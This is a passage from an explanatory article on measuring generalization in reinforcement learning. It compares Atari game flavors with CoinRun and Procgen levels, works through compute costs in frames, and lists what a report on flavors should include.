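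The lack of a split is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, because a published list of training and test flavors would fix it without any new software. A leaderboard would have little to rank until researchers agree on a split.

### Unequal changes and scores near the floor

In the survey's terms, game modes are "cardinal", meaning they are options with no order, while the number of enemies in a level is "ordinal", because five is more than four. This fits most flavors, although Hero's modes are ordered, since they start at successively later levels.

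The modes have no order, so nobody can say that one is further from the default than another. Generated levels also differ from each other by unknown amounts, and an experimenter knows less about a level that came from a random seed than about a mode with a description. Researchers who use generated levels average over many of them. The unequal size of the changes is a problem for Atari mostly because there are so few flavors to average over.

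Combining scores from different games is harder. Kirk and colleagues discuss the generalization gap, which for games is the training score minus the test score. For the unregularized agents, the gap is 31.2 in Freeway's m1d0 (31.4 minus 0.2) and 8,952.3 in Hero's m1d0 (9,034.4 minus 82.1), so an average of the two would almost entirely reflect Hero. Kirk and colleagues also note that an agent that plays at random in both training and test has a gap of zero, and that a gap may arise simply because the test is harder. They recommend reporting the gap in addition to the test score, not in place of it.

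Most agents fail the basic test, which may be a more important drawback. Training in one variant and testing in many others is the hardest of the three protocols that Kirk and colleagues describe for generated levels. They know of no purely generated benchmark that uses it, and suggest this is probably because it is so difficult. Other kinds of benchmarks that use a single training variant usually change only what the agent sees. Kirk and colleagues argue that standard methods are unlikely to succeed at all when a test involves values the agent has never encountered, and that unordered options such as modes are the hardest case.

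The scores in the DQN study fit this account. In seven of the nine target flavors, the unregularized agents either scored below the best constant action or closed no more than 12% of the gap between its score and that of an agent trained from scratch. A researcher would struggle to show a slight improvement in method in those seven flavors, because two agents that both fail get similar scores. Fine-tuning avoids the problem, since scores after 10 million frames in the target flavor were usually far enough apart to distinguish the agents. Training on two or three flavors instead of one may also help, since Kirk and colleagues say that even a little added variety can improve performance.

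### Whether cost explains it

The DQN study was expensive. Its search for dropout and L2 settings covered 35 combinations with five runs each, or 175 runs in Freeway alone. If each run lasted 50 million frames, that is 8.75 billion frames. The main results needed about 16.5 billion more, at five runs per average:

| Training | Frames |
|---|---|
| Four default flavors without regularization, to 100 million | 2.0 billion |
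| Four default flavors with regularization, to 50 million | 1.0 billion |
| Nine target flavors from scratch, to 100 million | 4.5 billion |
| Nine target flavors, fine-tuned in four ways, 50 million each | 9.0 billion |

Yet this is an ordinary amount of training for Atari research. Panahi and colleagues trained each agent in twelve games, with ten runs of 50 million frames per game, or 6 billion frames per agent. Their main comparison has five agents, for a total of 30 billion frames. They chose 50 million frames over a longer run to save computation, but still used more frames than the whole DQN study.

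A zero-shot test of one hundred episodes, each at most five minutes long, takes no more than 1.8 million frames, which is 3.6% of a 50-million-frame training run. Anyone who has just trained agents on the default games could test them on one alternate flavor per game with a few percent more compute.

The amount of training required better explains the missing reference scores. Training agents from scratch in nine flavors, with five runs of 50 million frames per flavor, takes 2.25 billion frames, while training the four sets of default agents under test takes only 1 billion. Researchers who want to compare learning algorithms in default games can use all their frames to train agents with those algorithms.

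### What CoinRun and Procgen offer

CoinRun and Procgen avoid several of these problems. CoinRun is the platform game in which Cobbe and colleagues tested regularization. Procgen, a later collection from the same OpenAI group, has 16 games whose levels are also procedurally generated.

| | Atari flavors | CoinRun | Procgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 48 with more than one flavor | 1 | 16 |
| Variants | 414 fixed flavors (2017 release) | Levels generated from seeds | Levels generated from seeds |
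| Training set | One flavor in the DQN study | 500 levels in the regularization tests | 200 levels in the standard protocol |
| Test set | Other flavors, as each study chooses | New levels | The full distribution of levels |

In CoinRun, an experimenter can set the exact number of training levels, as Mandi and colleagues did. Varying that number shows how much variety an agent needs before it can handle new levels. An average ALE game has too few modes and difficulty settings to test even ten different numbers.

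*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Procgen to illustrate the difference between memorizing training levels and generalizing to new ones, which Farebrother and his co-authors wanted to test. This difference can be measured directly in Procgen because training and test levels come from the same generator and are scored on the same scale.

Testing generalization on Procgen also takes less compute, for the same reason. A Procgen run may take as many frames as an Atari run, but it covers 200 levels, and testing on another level requires only more play. Experimenters can tell what a good score would be without training a separate agent from scratch on each test level. With Atari flavors, each new target adds five reference runs for that purpose.

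Interest in generalization has also moved beyond variants of familiar games. Luo and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, in which models such as GPT-6 Astra must discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions. Researchers who want to study that ability have little reason to start with variants of Atari games, such as Freeway with faster traffic.

### The case against purely generated levels

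Kirk and colleagues point out that when a seed determines everything about a generated level, the experimenter can meaningfully choose only the number of training levels. If an agent does worse on new levels, the score does not show whether new layouts, colors or enemies caused the drop. To find out, the experimenter has to label the levels or analyze the generator, and often has to rewrite the generator to set each factor separately. Kirk and colleagues conclude that purely generated benchmarks measure generalization in a broad sense but are a poor basis for research on particular kinds of it.

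Their catalogue of 55 environments lists Atari flavors as arcade games with a fixed set of unordered variants that change the dynamics, the observations and the starting states, but not the reward function. Even Freeway's collision penalty fits this description, since it changes where the chicken lands and leaves the reward for a crossing unchanged.

Only 19 of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' catalogue vary the dynamics, compared with 42 that vary the starting state and 29 that vary the observations. They explain that it is easier to redraw a scene or rearrange its objects than to build a simulator with adjustable rules. They list Procgen as varying only observations and starting states, so it can't replace a test with moving shields or faster bombs. Only one environment in the catalogue varies the dynamics alone. Freeway's m4d0 is similar, because it changes only the vehicles'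 speeds.

Flavors can also test whether an agent copes with familiar changes in new combinations. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulation that varies either friction or gravity during training, but never both at once, and then varies them together in the test. They consider this harder than a test where the agent has already seen the two vary together, because nothing in its training shows that they are independent. They add that such tests need variants with a known structure and are hard to validate in Procgen.

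Space Invaders has the necessary structure. In the hard version, the agent would train on the default mode and the four modes with a single change, then be tested on combinations. In an easier version, it would train on modes 0 to 11 and be tested on modes 12 to 15, the only modes that combine fast bombs with invisible aliens. It would practice every other pair of changes during training. If it did well with those pairs but failed the test, the new combination would be the likely cause, although the experimenter would have to train agents from scratch on modes 12 to 15 to check that those modes are not just harder.

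Kirk and colleagues' survey recommends environments that generate some content and let the experimenter control the rest, rather than flavors. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify parts of a dungeon in detail and have a generator fill in the remainder. For changes that are not visual, the survey also recommends visually simple environments because they save computation, so researchers interested only in changed dynamics should probably look outside Atari. Those who want to stay with Atari but need finer control than a switch allows edit the game's memory or rebuild the game. Toybox, for example, rebuilds three Atari games.

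### When to use flavors

Flavors are a good way to test a claim that a policy, or something it has learned, will survive a small, identifiable change to a known game. For example, one version of Lintunen and Machado's Freeway agent bases a skill on a signal that follows the two slowest cars. With an added training task that favors what the agent can control, the signal follows only the chicken's height on the screen. If this second signal ignores the cars, the skill based on it should still move the chicken up and down in m1d0 and m4d0, while a skill that depends on the cars may fail. Both skills could be run in those flavors without further training.

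Researchers can't use flavors to reliably estimate average performance over a large population of situations, which requires generated levels, or to measure how performance falls as a change to the game grows.

Whatever the question, a report on flavors should contain at least:

- **The split.** List every training, tuning and test flavor by number, with the ALE version, and say when and how the choice was made. Results from a flavor that helped to choose the settings belong in a separate column.
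- **The environment settings.** Give the probability of sticky actions, the frame skip, the action set, the time limit and whether the agent learns of a lost life.
- **A constant-action score for each test flavor.** Ten episodes with each of the 18 actions are enough to pick the best one. Another 100 episodes with that action then give a score free of the luck that helped it win.
- **Scores from scratch at equal frames.** For fine-tuning, this means one comparison at the same number of frames in the target flavor and another at the combined total, including default training.
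- **The score of every run.** Five runs are a reasonable minimum, and an average can hide one agent that learned the game and four that did not.

Raw scores should accompany any percentage.

A small study of Space Invaders could meet these requirements. Training five agents in the default flavor would take 250 million frames. Testing each of them in the other 31 flavors would take at most 279 million, and measuring the constant-action scores at most 156 million. Training five agents from scratch in each of modes 1, 2, 4 and 8, which change one thing at a time, would add 1 billion. The total is under 1.7 billion frames, less than a third of what Panahi and colleagues used for each agent. The study would give zero-shot scores for every flavor and comparisons with agents trained from scratch for those four modes.
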